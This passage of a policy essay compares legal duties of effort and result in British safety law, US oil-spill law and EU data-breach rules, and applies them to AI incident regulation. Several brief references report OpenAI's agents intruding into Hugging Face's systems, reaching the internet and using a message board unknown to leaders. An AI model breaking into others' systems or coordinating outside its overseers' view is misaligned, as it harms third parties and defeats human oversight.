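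The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, explained how these sections work together in *R v Chargot* (2008). Shaun Riley died in 2003 when his dumper truck tipped over on a construction site and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established its precise cause, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*. A jury still convicted his employer, the principal contractor and a director. They argued on appeal that the prosecution should have had to prove specific breaches of duty, as 9 St John Street's *Chargot Limited* recounts, but the Lords unanimously disagreed.

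Lord Hope said that sections 2 and 3 "describe a result which the employer must achieve or prevent". The prosecution has to prove only that the employer failed to do this. The employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more. An injury at work will usually be enough to prove the employer's failure, but if nobody is hurt, the prosecution has to identify the risk and show how the employer breached its duty.

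The Court of Appeal in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009) applied this reasoning after a nine-year-old boy leaned through a gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button. The gate opened and crushed him against a pillar. The trial judge stopped the section 3 case against the company that had automated the gate, partly because he thought the company could not have foreseen the risk. The appeal judges revived the case. The prosecution had to prove only that the company had exposed people to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, not that the risk was foreseeable or that the company had caused the death. Foreseeability might still matter to the company's defence.

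An employer that has done everything reasonably practicable commits no offence even if someone dies, so the duty is one of effort. But the prosecution has to prove only that the required result was not achieved, as it would if the duty were to guarantee that result. Sections 2 and 3 cover only health, safety and welfare, so they would not apply to the intrusion into Hugging Face's computer systems. Under a similar statute for AI incidents, a prosecutor would need to show only that OpenAI's agents had got into those systems. OpenAI would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and any gap in its account of who knew about the message board would count against it.

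### Whether the reversed burden is fair

Criminal courts normally require the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In *R v Davies* (2002), a case brought after a reversing digger crushed a subcontractor to death, the Court of Appeal considered whether section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence. The judges acknowledged that a jury might convict the head of the plant hire firm despite a reasonable doubt about whether he could have done more, but they upheld the reversed burden of proof as proportionate.

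The Court of Appeal in *R v AH Ltd* (2021) summarised their reasons. People who choose to run a business in a regulated field accept the controls that come with it. The prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed the duty and exposed someone to a risk. The defendant knows what precautions it took and why, so it should not find them hard to prove. If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, the trial would turn on what the regulator thought the defendant should have done. Prosecutors might then fail in the most complicated cases, where only the defendant has the relevant expertise. Another reason in *Davies* was that the defendant did not face prison.

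That last reason no longer holds, because in 2008 Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to two years. In *AH Ltd*, a care home company and its director faced trial after a resident died from scalding bathwater. The company's lawyer argued that HSE had ample powers to investigate, that both sides called experts in almost every such case, and that nobody should go to prison when a jury was unsure of their guilt. The court refused permission to appeal, mainly because the Lords had approved *Davies* in *Chargot*. Green and Moody (2021) observe in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* that the court dealt with the main issue in just three paragraphs.

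The objection is strong for individuals who could go to prison, but weaker for companies facing fines. Despite section 40, HSE advises prosecutors to present evidence of what the defendant could have done, so the reversed burden does not spare them all that work. The reversed burden matters most when the defendant holds the missing evidence. Developers would often hold it after an AI incident, since few people outside a leading laboratory understand its systems. A legislature could reverse the burden for penalties on developers and keep the ordinary rule for their staff.

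### Commission v United Kingdom

The European Commission thought the British standard was too weak for EU law. A 1989 directive on safety at work requires employers to "ensure" that workers are safe and healthy in everything connected with their jobs. The Commission first complained in 1997 and sued in 2005. The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) sets out both sides' arguments.

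The Commission accepted that no employer could provide a workplace free of all risk, but argued that an employer must remain responsible for the consequences of any event that harmed its workers' health or safety. The only exceptions were those in Article 5(4) of the directive, which covers unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control and exceptional events whose consequences it could not have avoided even with all due care. The Commission compared these to *force majeure*. British law also allowed employers to avoid responsibility by arguing that a precaution cost too much.

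The Commission relied on the directive's preamble, which warns against subordinating safety to "purely economic considerations". It also pointed out that some earlier directives had included the words "reasonably practicable", and that a working party had rejected a British and Irish request to include them in this one.

The British government replied that the directive created a general duty to provide a safe workplace, not to guarantee one. Other articles set out what the duty involved, for example by requiring employers to assess risks and replace dangerous equipment or substances with safer ones. The principle of proportionality also limited what employers had to do. In the government's view, the directive left each country to decide who was liable for accidents. Britain had chosen criminal penalties, which it said deterred employers more than damages they could insure against. Injured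 workers could claim social security and sue an employer that had been careless. As a fallback, the government argued that the British defence matched Article 5(4) exactly. That was harder to defend, because Article 5(4) does not mention cost.

The Court dismissed the action on 14 June 2007. It considered separately who is liable for an accident and how much safety an employer must provide. On liability, it held that the duty to "ensure" safety did not specify any form of liability, let alone liability without fault. During drafting, Britain and Ireland had wanted the extra words because common-law judges might otherwise read an absolute duty literally, so rejecting the words did not amount to choosing strict liability. The optional exceptions in Article 5(4) also did not imply that countries had to impose strict liability in all other cases. Finally, the Commission had failed to show that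 strict liability was the only way to improve workers' safety.

The Commission's own concessions weakened its argument about the extent of the duty. It had accepted that an employer might reasonably take no precautions against a very small risk, provided that the employer remained responsible if an accident followed. The Court found that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what the duty required apart from that liability. The Commission had the burden of proof and lost because, without that explanation, it could not show that British law required too little.

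The Court did not decide whether an employer may refuse a precaution because of its cost. McDonald, in *Being reasonable*, warned that the matter might not be settled, because Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court, doubted defences that rested on more than technical grounds. Mengozzi had still recommended dismissing the case. ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers’ health and safety* (2007) reported that the Court had accepted financial limits on the duty, but the Court had held only that the Commission had not proved its case. The question still matters in Ireland, which remains in the EU and uses the same phrase in its safety law.

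HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) gave Britain's rate of fatal workplace accidents in 2003 as 1.1 per 100,000 workers, compared with an EU average of 2.5. This suggests that a country can have comparatively safe workplaces without imposing a strict duty to guarantee safety. The British standard may not have caused the difference, since countries also differ in their industries and enforcement.

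### Major-hazard sites

The same tension exists in the rules for sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances, such as fuel depots and chemical works. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, which implemented an EU directive, operators must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences for people and the environment. HSE regards this as equivalent to reducing the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, though it acknowledges that the courts have the final say. Read literally, however, the words impose a duty of result, because a major accident would itself suggest that the operator had left out a necessary measure.

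HSE's reading is sensible for preventing accidents, because nobody can store thousands of tonnes of petrol without any risk of fire. It is less convincing for some steps that limit an accident's consequences. An operator can guarantee that it will sound the alarm and call the fire brigade, even though it cannot guarantee that it will put out a fire within an hour.

Prosecutors could also lose the reversed burden of proof under this reading. Section 40 applies to duties that the law limits to what is practicable or reasonably practicable, and the major-hazard duty does not contain those words. A court could therefore treat it as an effort duty and still require the prosecution to prove that the operator did too little. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by also charging the operator under sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act.

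Operators of the most hazardous sites must also send the authorities a safety report explaining how they control the dangers. HSE's *Highly flammable liquids* tells assessors to check that the operator has identified every major accident hazard and worked out how far an accident could spread and how severe it could be. Assessors record any deficiencies and state what further information or analysis they need. These operators must also prepare emergency plans and test them at least every three years.

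### Who knows what a precaution costs

The main criticism of reasonable practicability is that companies know the costs of a precaution much better than regulators do. An operator that does not want to install a safety system can exaggerate the price, the disruption or the lost production, and an inspector may be unable to tell.

HSE's rules on costs make it harder for a company to justify refusing a safety measure. The company cannot count the cost of unnecessarily expensive equipment, and it must subtract any savings from the measure. It can count permanently lost production, but not oil that it can extract after the work. If lost production is a major reason for refusing a measure, the company should show that the measure would still not be reasonably practicable if the work were done during planned maintenance.

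The reversed burden also helps, because a company that cannot support its figures in court loses. But this happens only after a prosecution has begun, often after someone has died. Safety reports give the regulator information earlier. Where operators must submit a safety case or plan at the design stage, HSE can reject it, ask for a different option or stop further work if the design does not reduce risks far enough. This depends on inspectors understanding the technology well enough to question what the operator has left out. A Californian AI developer's published framework has some of the same content as a safety report, but under SB 53 no official can reject it as inadequate.

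Others criticise the standard for requiring too much. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute's words, as Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* reports. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* adds that *Edwards* was a civil claim that predated the 1974 Act. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the Prime Minister, recommended legislation to replace the test with one of proportionality. Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* says that cost-to-benefit ratios of up to 10 to 1 have dramatically affected how companies build nuclear plants. According to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*, the Prime Minister accepted all the review's recommendations in principle in November 2025 and promised to implement them within two years.

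If the disproportion factor in HSE's example fell from 10 to 1, the company would not have to spend more than £9,283 to remove the risk of an explosion that could kill 20 people. That may be the right amount if the estimates are accurate. HSE defends the larger margin partly because it compensates for imprecise estimates, which have worse consequences when the risk is high. This argument is stronger for frontier AI, where a developer's estimate of the risk could be wrong by far more than a factor of three.

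## Oil spills in the United States: response plans and strict liability

Unlike British safety law, which applies the same standard to most of an employer's duties, American law on oil spills sets different standards for different duties. A company whose tanker or well leaks must pay for the harm even if it was careful, but it does not have to guarantee that its crews will recover the oil. Many of these rules come from the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

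### The *Exxon Valdez* spill

The Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound just after midnight on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 258,000 barrels of crude oil. Alyeska, the oil company consortium that ran the nearby pipeline terminal, had a plan that called for equipment to reach a spill within five hours. But its response barge was out of service and workers had to load it first, so it arrived about 14 hours after the grounding. Crews had recovered little of the oil when a storm spread it along the coast a few days later.

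The general federal liability rules were also weak. Under the older provisions that remain in the U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability*, a tanker's owner owed the government at most $150 per gross ton for cleanup, or about $14 million for a ship of that size. To recover more, the government had to show wilful negligence or misconduct that the owner itself knew about, so a captain's recklessness might not have been enough.

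Exxon said it spent about $2.1 billion cleaning up the Exxon Valdez spill, and it paid about $1 billion to settle civil and criminal cases with the federal and state governments. Fishermen and other private claimants waited much longer. A jury awarded them $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, but the Supreme Court cut this to about $500 million in 2008.

The 1990 Act and the Clean Water Act, which it amended, now set these standards:

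| Duty | Standard | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Not to spill oil | Result | Penalty for each day or barrel, even without fault |
| Report a spill | Result, once the person in charge knows of it | Criminal penalties; no limit on liability |
| Have an approved plan, with people and equipment secured | Result | The ship or facility may not handle oil |
| Clean up a worst-case spill | Effort, "to the maximum extent practicable" | No automatic breach |
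| Obey federal cleanup orders | Result, unless the company has "sufficient cause" | Penalty of up to three times the resulting public cost; no limit on liability |
| Cooperate with officials | Effort: "all reasonable cooperation" | No limit on liability |
| Pay for cleanup and damage | Strict liability, up to a limit | Claimants can sue or turn to a public fund |

### Liability without fault

The *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* adopts the standard of liability in the earlier water pollution law, which courts had already interpreted as strict, although its definition of liability does not use the phrase "strict liability". The "responsible party" is the owner or operator of a ship, or the company that holds the lease or permit for an offshore well. It must pay for cleanup, damage to property and natural resources, lost profits and the extra public services that a spill requires.

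A company responsible for an oil spill avoids liability only if it proves that an act of God, an act of war or a third party was the sole cause. If it blames a third party, it must also prove that it handled the oil with due care and took precautions against foreseeable interference. Under the U.S. Code, employees, agents and nearly all contractors do not count as third parties. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from avoiding liability by blaming a supplier whose software the developer's AI agents had exploited.

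In return for strict liability, the Act limits how much the responsible party owes. The U.S. Code sets the limit for a large tanker at $3,000 per gross ton if it has a single hull and $1,900 otherwise. The operator of an offshore well owes all cleanup costs plus up to $75 million for other damage, which regulators had raised to about $168 million by 2023 to reflect inflation. These limits can be far below the cost of a disaster. At the original 1990 rate of $1,200 per ton, the limit for the *Exxon Valdez* would have been about $114 million, roughly 5% of what Exxon said it spent on cleanup.

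The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress has financed mainly through a tax on oil, can pay for cleanup and for claims that the spiller does not cover. The judges in the seabed mining case could only suggest such a fund.

### How a company loses the limit

The limit does not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation caused the spill. A violation by an employee or contractor is enough, even if the company's leaders didn't know about it, so this limit is much easier to break than the old one. The 1994 jury found both Exxon and its captain reckless, so the limit would probably not have protected Exxon if the Act had already applied.

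A company can also lose the limit on its liability if, after the spill, it fails to report a spill that it "knows or has reason to know" about, refuses officials' reasonable requests for help, or disobeys a cleanup order without sufficient cause. The same failures remove its defences. For example, the owner of a well-guarded oil depot might owe nothing if a vandal opened a valve, but would be liable without limit if it then hid the spill.

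The Act thus rewards effort but still makes the company pay. A company can predict its maximum bill for damage only if it is careful, reports promptly and cooperates. The words "reason to know" also make it harder for a company to benefit from poor internal communication. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could not easily have relied on its leaders' ignorance of the agents' message board.

This incentive works only while the company can still lose its liability limit. A company that has plainly caused a spill by breaking a safety regulation has already lost that limit, so it gains nothing under these provisions by cooperating afterwards. The penalty rules partly make up for this, because a court setting a civil penalty must consider the "nature, extent, and degree of success" of the company's efforts to reduce the spill's effects. The company therefore gets more credit if its efforts succeed.

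The person in charge must notify the government immediately on learning of a spill, and can go to prison for up to five years for failing to do so. Prosecutors cannot use the notification against that individual in a criminal case, except for perjury or a false statement, but companies do not have this protection.

### What a response plan must contain

The owner of a tanker, an offshore facility or a hazardous onshore facility must plan for a worst-case spill. For a ship, this means losing all its cargo in bad weather. For a facility, it means the largest foreseeable spill in bad weather. The plan must:

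- fit with the federal and local spill plans
- name a "qualified individual" with full authority to start the cleanup
- secure, by contract or other approved means, the private crews and equipment needed to remove the oil as far as practicable
- describe training, equipment tests, unannounced drills and the crew's own response

The owner must update the plan periodically and submit significant changes for approval.

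The Coast Guard set the detailed rules for tankers in *Vessel Response Plans* (1996), where it said that Congress wanted private companies to supply most of the people and equipment. The qualified individual, or an alternate, must be available 24 hours a day and able to hire contractors without waiting for permission. In some cases, instead of signing a formal contract, a contractor can confirm in writing what it will provide and let the Coast Guard check that the resources exist.

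The rules also require owners to plan for smaller spills. The Coast Guard set the middle level at 2,500 barrels because about 99% of tanker spills between 1985 and 1989 were no larger. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 100 times that amount in the same period. A plan based only on ordinary experience would therefore have been adequate for almost every spill, but not for the most damaging one, which is a good reason to require a worst-case plan as well.

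Officials must review the plan, require changes if it falls short, and approve it if it complies. They can let a ship or facility operate for up to two years during the review if the owner certifies that it has secured the necessary resources. California's frontier AI law requires no such approval.

Owners must also practise their response plans. For tankers, the main exercises include quarterly contact with the qualified individual, a yearly tabletop exercise for the management team, and a yearly deployment of the contractor's equipment. The owner must exercise the whole plan every three years, and at least one exercise a year must be unannounced. The government also runs surprise drills. Such drills would have had a fair chance of revealing that Alyeska's barge was out of service.

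The U.S. Code does not let a company avoid liability under the 1990 Act by arguing that it followed an approved response plan.

### Planning criteria and performance standards

Coast Guard rules specify how much equipment a tanker owner must arrange and how quickly it should arrive. Under the rules, these figures are "planning criteria, not performance standards". According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of this subpart* (2008), an owner complies if its plan ensures that adequate resources are available. If equipment arrives late after an accident, the owner has not necessarily broken the planning rules.

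If an owner has a contract with a salvage team that can normally reach a port in 12 hours, but a storm delays the team's arrival to 20 hours, the owner has probably complied. If the team was late because it never owned the necessary tug, the owner has probably not complied, because the plan never secured that tug. The Coast Guard considers all the circumstances when deciding whether to take enforcement action, so the delay can still be evidence of a bad plan.

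The policy dates from a 1993 interim rule, according to MarineLink, but it became a major concern when the Coast Guard wrote its rules on salvage and firefighting. One commenter feared that officials would judge a response by whether it met the specified times rather than by whether it was timely and appropriate. Another objected that a 16-hour deadline for writing a salvage plan could force the team into poor decisions. Twenty-seven commenters asked the agency to keep stressing that the times were for planning.

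The Coast Guard (2008) agreed, but kept the response times. It reasoned that owners and contractors needed realistic figures to write into their contracts, even though the assumptions behind those figures might not hold in a real accident. The times also covered steps that a contractor could largely control. For example, the time for refloating a grounded ship ends when officials have approved the salvage plan and the equipment is on board, not when the ship floats. Owners that could not find a suitable contractor in their area could request a temporary waiver for some services.

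Under this approach, the owner must achieve a definite result before a spill, because the contracts and equipment are either in place or not. During the spill, it owes effort, because weather and other emergencies may defeat even a good plan. A legislature could do the same for AI by requiring developers to show in advance that they can isolate a system within an hour. The drawback is that, unless inspectors test the planning assumptions, an owner can meet the criteria on paper with equipment that would achieve little at sea.

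An owner must also follow its plan during a spill unless the federal official in charge decides that something else would work faster or better. Congress added this exception in 1996 so that an owner could, for example, use a closer ship that was not in its plan.

### Who directs the cleanup

The National Contingency Plan, a set of federal regulations, assigns spill-response duties in advance. It gives each area a federal on-scene coordinator, usually a Coast Guard officer on the coast and an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official inland. Local committees of officials prepare more detailed plans, which list equipment and the places that most need protection.

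The company that spilled the oil normally supplies and pays for the cleanup, but the coordinator can direct it. If the spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the federal government must direct all public and private efforts. After a worst-case spill, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Response to worst case discharges* also requires the coordinator to make the company carry out the worst-case part of its plan. Before 1990, federal officials could more easily leave the company in charge if they thought it was cleaning up properly.

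In practice, the coordinator, state officials and the company set objectives together through a unified command. They try to agree, but the coordinator makes the final decision. This lets the government use the company's engineers and equipment without giving the company a veto.

Contractors might hesitate to join a cleanup if they risked being sued for making it worse. The Clean Water Act therefore shields responders from liability for cleanup costs and damage if they act in line with the National Contingency Plan or on federal orders. The spiller pays for that damage instead, so victims can still claim compensation. The immunity does not cover the spiller, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, or claims for injury or death. That seems a fair balance, because responders have little control over the emergency and often have to act before they have all the facts.

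### The approved plan and Deepwater Horizon

BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico tested most of this regime. On 20 April, the company's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. FDLP's *Deep Water* puts the spill at nearly 5 million barrels.

BP had an approved regional response plan, dated June 2009. The statute that requires response plans for tankers also required this one, but under the Interior Department's rules for offshore facilities instead of the Coast Guard's rules for tankers. BP's largest scenario assumed a well leaking 250,000 barrels a day, and its plan stated that contractors could recover nearly 500,000. The real well released about 62,000 barrels a day at first, about an eighth of that stated capacity, and less later.

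On the busiest day, with more than 6,000 vessels and nearly 48,000 people at work, responders recovered about 27,000 barrels, far less than that. Skimmers, the vessels and machines that collect oil from the surface, removed only about 3% of the total. The shortfall was partly due to the planning formula, which counted 20% of what each skimmer could pump in 24 hours without properly allowing for how thinly oil spreads or how long crews spend looking for it.

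The plan also contained nothing on how to deal with a deepwater blowout, according to PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from an advocacy group for public employees. It listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the area's sensitive wildlife. PEER concluded that no regulator had seriously read the plan. Approval is a weak safeguard if reviewers lack the time or knowledge to challenge what a company submits.

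BP's only proven way to stop the well was to drill a relief well, which takes months. In May its engineers lowered a steel dome over the leak, but icy crystals of gas and water clogged it. They then tried to force the oil back down with heavy drilling mud, which also failed. A new cap finally stopped the flow on 15 July. According to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), the presidential commission's staff found that industry and government were completely unprepared before the blowout, but that their response afterwards was impressive.

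The staff blamed the lack of preparation partly on years of underinvestment in containment technology. A duty to do what is "practicable" has a serious weakness here, because if the whole industry neglects a technology, a company can truthfully say that nothing better is available. Regulators can deal with this by requiring companies to have a capability before they start work. After the spill, the Interior Department required companies drilling in deep water to show that they had access to equipment for capping and containing a blowout. Several large oil companies jointly set up a business to provide it.

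For the first time, the government declared a "spill of national significance" and appointed a national incident commander, Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard. But BP employees worked throughout the command structure and sometimes supervised federal staff, which made it harder for the public to see who was in charge.

Officials overruled BP on some matters. They had it drill a second relief well as a backup, and in late May they ordered it to cut its use of dispersants, chemicals that break up oil, by 75%. But BP had earlier resisted the EPA's demand for a less toxic dispersant, saying it had found no better product, and the Coast Guard later granted many exemptions from the cut. The government could legally give BP orders but depended on it for ships, equipment and much of its information. Officials dealing with a rogue AI system would probably depend on its developer in the same way.

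### The gross-negligence finding and what BP paid

BP said in 2010 that it would not rely on the $75 million limit, so the courts did not need to decide whether it had lost that protection. BP's degree of fault still affected its penalties. In September 2014 Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, found that BP's gross negligence and wilful misconduct had caused the spill. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to Halliburton, the contractor that had cemented the well.

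In January 2015 Judge Barbier found that 3.19 million barrels of oil had escaped into the Gulf, not counting what BP had captured. The government had estimated a higher total flow. At the rates then in force, the maximum penalty was $1,100 per barrel, or about $3.5 billion, unless there was gross negligence, which raised it to $4,300 per barrel, or about $13.7 billion.

Barbier also found that BP, though it had failed badly at preventing the spill, had not been grossly negligent in preparing to stop a blowout or in trying to stop this one. BP still had to pay for the damage done on all 87 days of the spill, because its liability for the oil did not depend on how well it responded.

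In 2016 a court approved a settlement with the federal government and five states worth up to $20.8 billion:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clean Water Act penalty | $5.5 billion |
| Damage to natural resources | Up to $8.8 billion |
| Economic claims by the five states | $4.9 billion |
| Claims by local governments | Up to $1 billion |
| Other federal claims | About $0.6 billion |

The penalty alone was $2 billion more than the maximum BP could have faced without gross negligence. BP had separately agreed in 2012 to pay $4 billion in a criminal case, pleading guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter and to obstructing Congress by understating how fast the oil was flowing. By early 2018, BP put the total cost of the spill at about $65 billion before tax, including cleanup and private claims.

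Few companies could have paid that much. The 1990 Act requires operators in federal waters to prove they can cover at least $35 million in claims, and regulators can raise this minimum to at most $150 million. If a small operator had drilled the same well, it would have owed about the same damages, but most of its victims would have had to rely on the public fund.

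## Data breaches and cyber incidents in the EU

EU law on personal data is less strict than American law on oil spills, which makes an oil company pay for a spill however careful it was. An organisation that loses people's data owes them compensation only if it broke the rules, but it usually has to prove that it followed them. It also has very little time to report the loss.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, places most of these duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 32 requires measures that provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk", such as encryption, the ability to restore lost data and regular testing. The controller must consider the state of the art, the cost, how it uses the data, and how likely and severe the harm to people could be. This is a duty of effort,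 and unlike British safety law, it does not require a measure's cost to be grossly disproportionate to the risk before a company can refuse it.

Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR apply after a personal data breach, which can mean losing, destroying or altering data as well as exposing it. The controller must notify the national regulator "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay, but with no fixed number of hours.

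### When a company becomes "aware"

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, interprets these rules in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A controller is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first investigate briefly, and the 72 hours do not run during that time.

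This could reward a company for investigating slowly, so the EDPB adds two safeguards. A controller must act on any initial alert, and if it doesn't act promptly and a breach did occur, the regulator may treat this as a failure to notify. The controller must also have systems for detecting breaches and passing warnings up to the right level of management. Under a similar rule for AI, the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026 would at least have had a duty to investigate.

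The guidelines do not specify whose knowledge of a breach starts the notification period. Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, complained that employees in some companies delay telling senior management because they believe this postpones the deadline. Rasle called that belief mistaken, and two rulings support him. In 2020 the Irish regulator fined Twitter's Dublin company €450,000 for notifying it of a breach too late, on 8 January 2019. Lawyers at Twitter's American parent had recognised the problem by 3 January, but staff did not tell the Dublin company's data protection officer until 7 January. The regulator held that the Dublin company should have known by 3 January. In the *Deutsche Wohnen* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that regulators can fine a company under the GDPR even if its management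 knew nothing of the infringement, provided the company acted intentionally or negligently.

The words "where feasible" allow a controller to notify after 72 hours, but it must give reasons for the delay. For example, a controller that discovers several similar breaches while investigating the first may take longer and report them together, though the EDPB says this should not become routine. Not knowing how many people a breach affected is no reason to wait, because the controller can estimate the number and send further details later. It also faces no penalty for a false alarm, such as reporting the loss of a USB key that later turns up in the office. The 72-hour limit is therefore a duty of result that allows an excuse for delay, but the excuse is hard to use because the controller can send a partial report on time.

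### The Bulgarian tax agency case

In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The breach affected more than 6 million people. One of them, known in court papers as VB, sued the agency for 1,000 leva (about €510). She feared that someone might blackmail, assault or even kidnap her, but did not claim that anyone had misused her data.

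The agency produced documents to show that it had taken all necessary precautions, and argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because VB had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the main legal questions to the CJEU, which answered them in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). Porcedda (2024) calls it the first CJEU case on data breaches and cybercrime under the GDPR.

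The CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage risk and "in no way purports to eliminate" it. It also requires them to be able to show that their measures are appropriate. The judges reasoned that this second requirement would make no sense if controllers had to prevent every breach, because evidence of their precautions would then be irrelevant.

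But the controller has to prove that its security was adequate. The judges based this mainly on the GDPR's wording, but they also gave two practical reasons. Controllers that bear the burden of proof have more reason to do everything they can to prevent breaches. And if victims had to prove what was wrong with the controller's security, their right to compensation would lose much of its value.

National courts must examine the substance of the security measures in two stages. They first identify the risks and assess how likely and severe each one is. They then decide whether the measures suited those risks, considering their content, how the controller applied them and their practical effect. An expert's report can help, but courts do not always need one and cannot treat it as conclusive.

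The agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had caused the breach. It had to prove that it was in no way responsible, for example by showing that no failing of its own had caused the damage. VB's fear could count as damage, but she had to show that she had suffered it, and the Bulgarian court had to check that it was well founded.

### What the burden of proof does to an effort duty

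Article 32 still imposes a duty of effort after this ruling, but a controller can now lose a case without anyone identifying what it should have done differently. The Sofia court dismissed VB's claim for lack of proof, which under the CJEU's rule would count against the agency instead.

Companies therefore need evidence from before the attack, such as risk assessments, test results and records of why they rejected a security measure. A company with good security but poor records could lose its case. This may encourage paperwork for its own sake, but the requirement to examine how measures worked in practice limits the value of a policy that nobody followed.

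If legislators applied the same rule to AI incidents, a favourable report from an outside evaluator would help a developer but would not decide the case.

Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, tested how far an organisation can rely on the CJEU's first holding. Between February 2022 and April 2024, one of its employees looked at the accounts of 3,573 customers without a work-related reason. The employee did so more than 6,600 times, according to Reuters' *Italy data protection agency fines Intesa Sanpaolo $36 million over data breach* (2026). The bank argued that a breach does not prove that security was inadequate, and that misuse by an authorised employee is hard to tell apart from normal work.

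The Italian regulator, the Garante, rejected this defence and fined the bank €31.8 million in March 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Insider threat in focus* (2026), the Garante accepted that the law does not require perfection, but found that the bank could not show its safeguards were adequate. Because staff had broad access to customer records, the bank needed stronger controls, especially for higher-risk customers such as politicians. Any difficulty in detecting misuse was a reason to do more.

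The Garante relied heavily on the fact that the misuse had continued for two years, which comes close to judging the bank by the result. That still seems consistent with the CJEU's ruling, because a control that misses thousands of improper searches has had little practical effect. A single intrusion through a previously unknown flaw would be much weaker evidence that a company's security was inadequate.

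### Fines for late and incomplete reports

Booking.com, the Dutch travel website, was fined €475,000 solely for reporting a data breach late. Hunton's *Dutch Regulator Fines Booking.com 475,000 Euros for Late Breach Reporting* reports that criminals had obtained the data of more than 4,000 customers. The company learned of the breach on 13 January 2019 but did not notify the regulator until 7 February, 22 days after the deadline. The Dutch regulator imposed the fine even though the company had tried to limit the damage by telling customers on 4 February and offering to compensate their losses, according to the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*.

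Intesa's reporting was worse. An internal alert flagged the employee's conduct on 9 October 2023, but the bank did not notify the Garante until 17 July 2024, more than nine months later. Even if the 72 hours had started on 4 July, when the bank finished analysing its access logs, the report would have been late. It also mentioned only nine customers. In an earlier order, the Garante (2024) noted that the bank had submitted it as final. The bank added information in August, but the true scale of the breach emerged only from press reports in October and the Garante's investigation.

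It is unclear how much of the €31.8 million fine was for the reporting failures. Lewis Silkin says the Garante considered the delay when setting the fine, but the provisions listed in Enforcement Tracker's *Intesa Sanpaolo S.p.A* concern security, accountability and the duty to inform customers, and do not include Article 33.

The fines on Meta show more clearly how small the penalties for notification failures are compared with those for failing to protect data. In December 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €251 million over a breach, reported in September 2018, that affected about 29 million Facebook accounts. Only €8 million was for leaving required details out of the notification and €3 million for poor records of the breach, according to GRC Report's *Meta Slapped with €251 Million Fine for 2018 Facebook Data Breach*. Most of the rest was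 for failing to design its systems to protect data. The decision came more than six years after the breach was reported, too late for a fine to get useful information to the people affected.

### Staged reports under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Two newer EU laws reduce the conflict between speed and accuracy by requiring several reports. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), called NIS2, covers mainly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers manufacturers of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and its main product requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

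| Report | GDPR | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | None | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours, where feasible | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | No fixed date, but further details without undue delay | One month after the notification | Vulnerability: 14 days after a corrective measure is available. Severe incident: one month after the notification |

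The 24-hour and 72-hour periods run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act omit the words "where feasible", so their deadlines are stricter than the GDPR's. They are also shorter than the five days the AI Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach.

In the early warning under NIS2, an organisation only has to say, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and any available technical signs that could help others detect the same attack. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report and completes the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. As with the AI Code, no deadline requires the organisation to find the cause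 while it is still responding to the attack.

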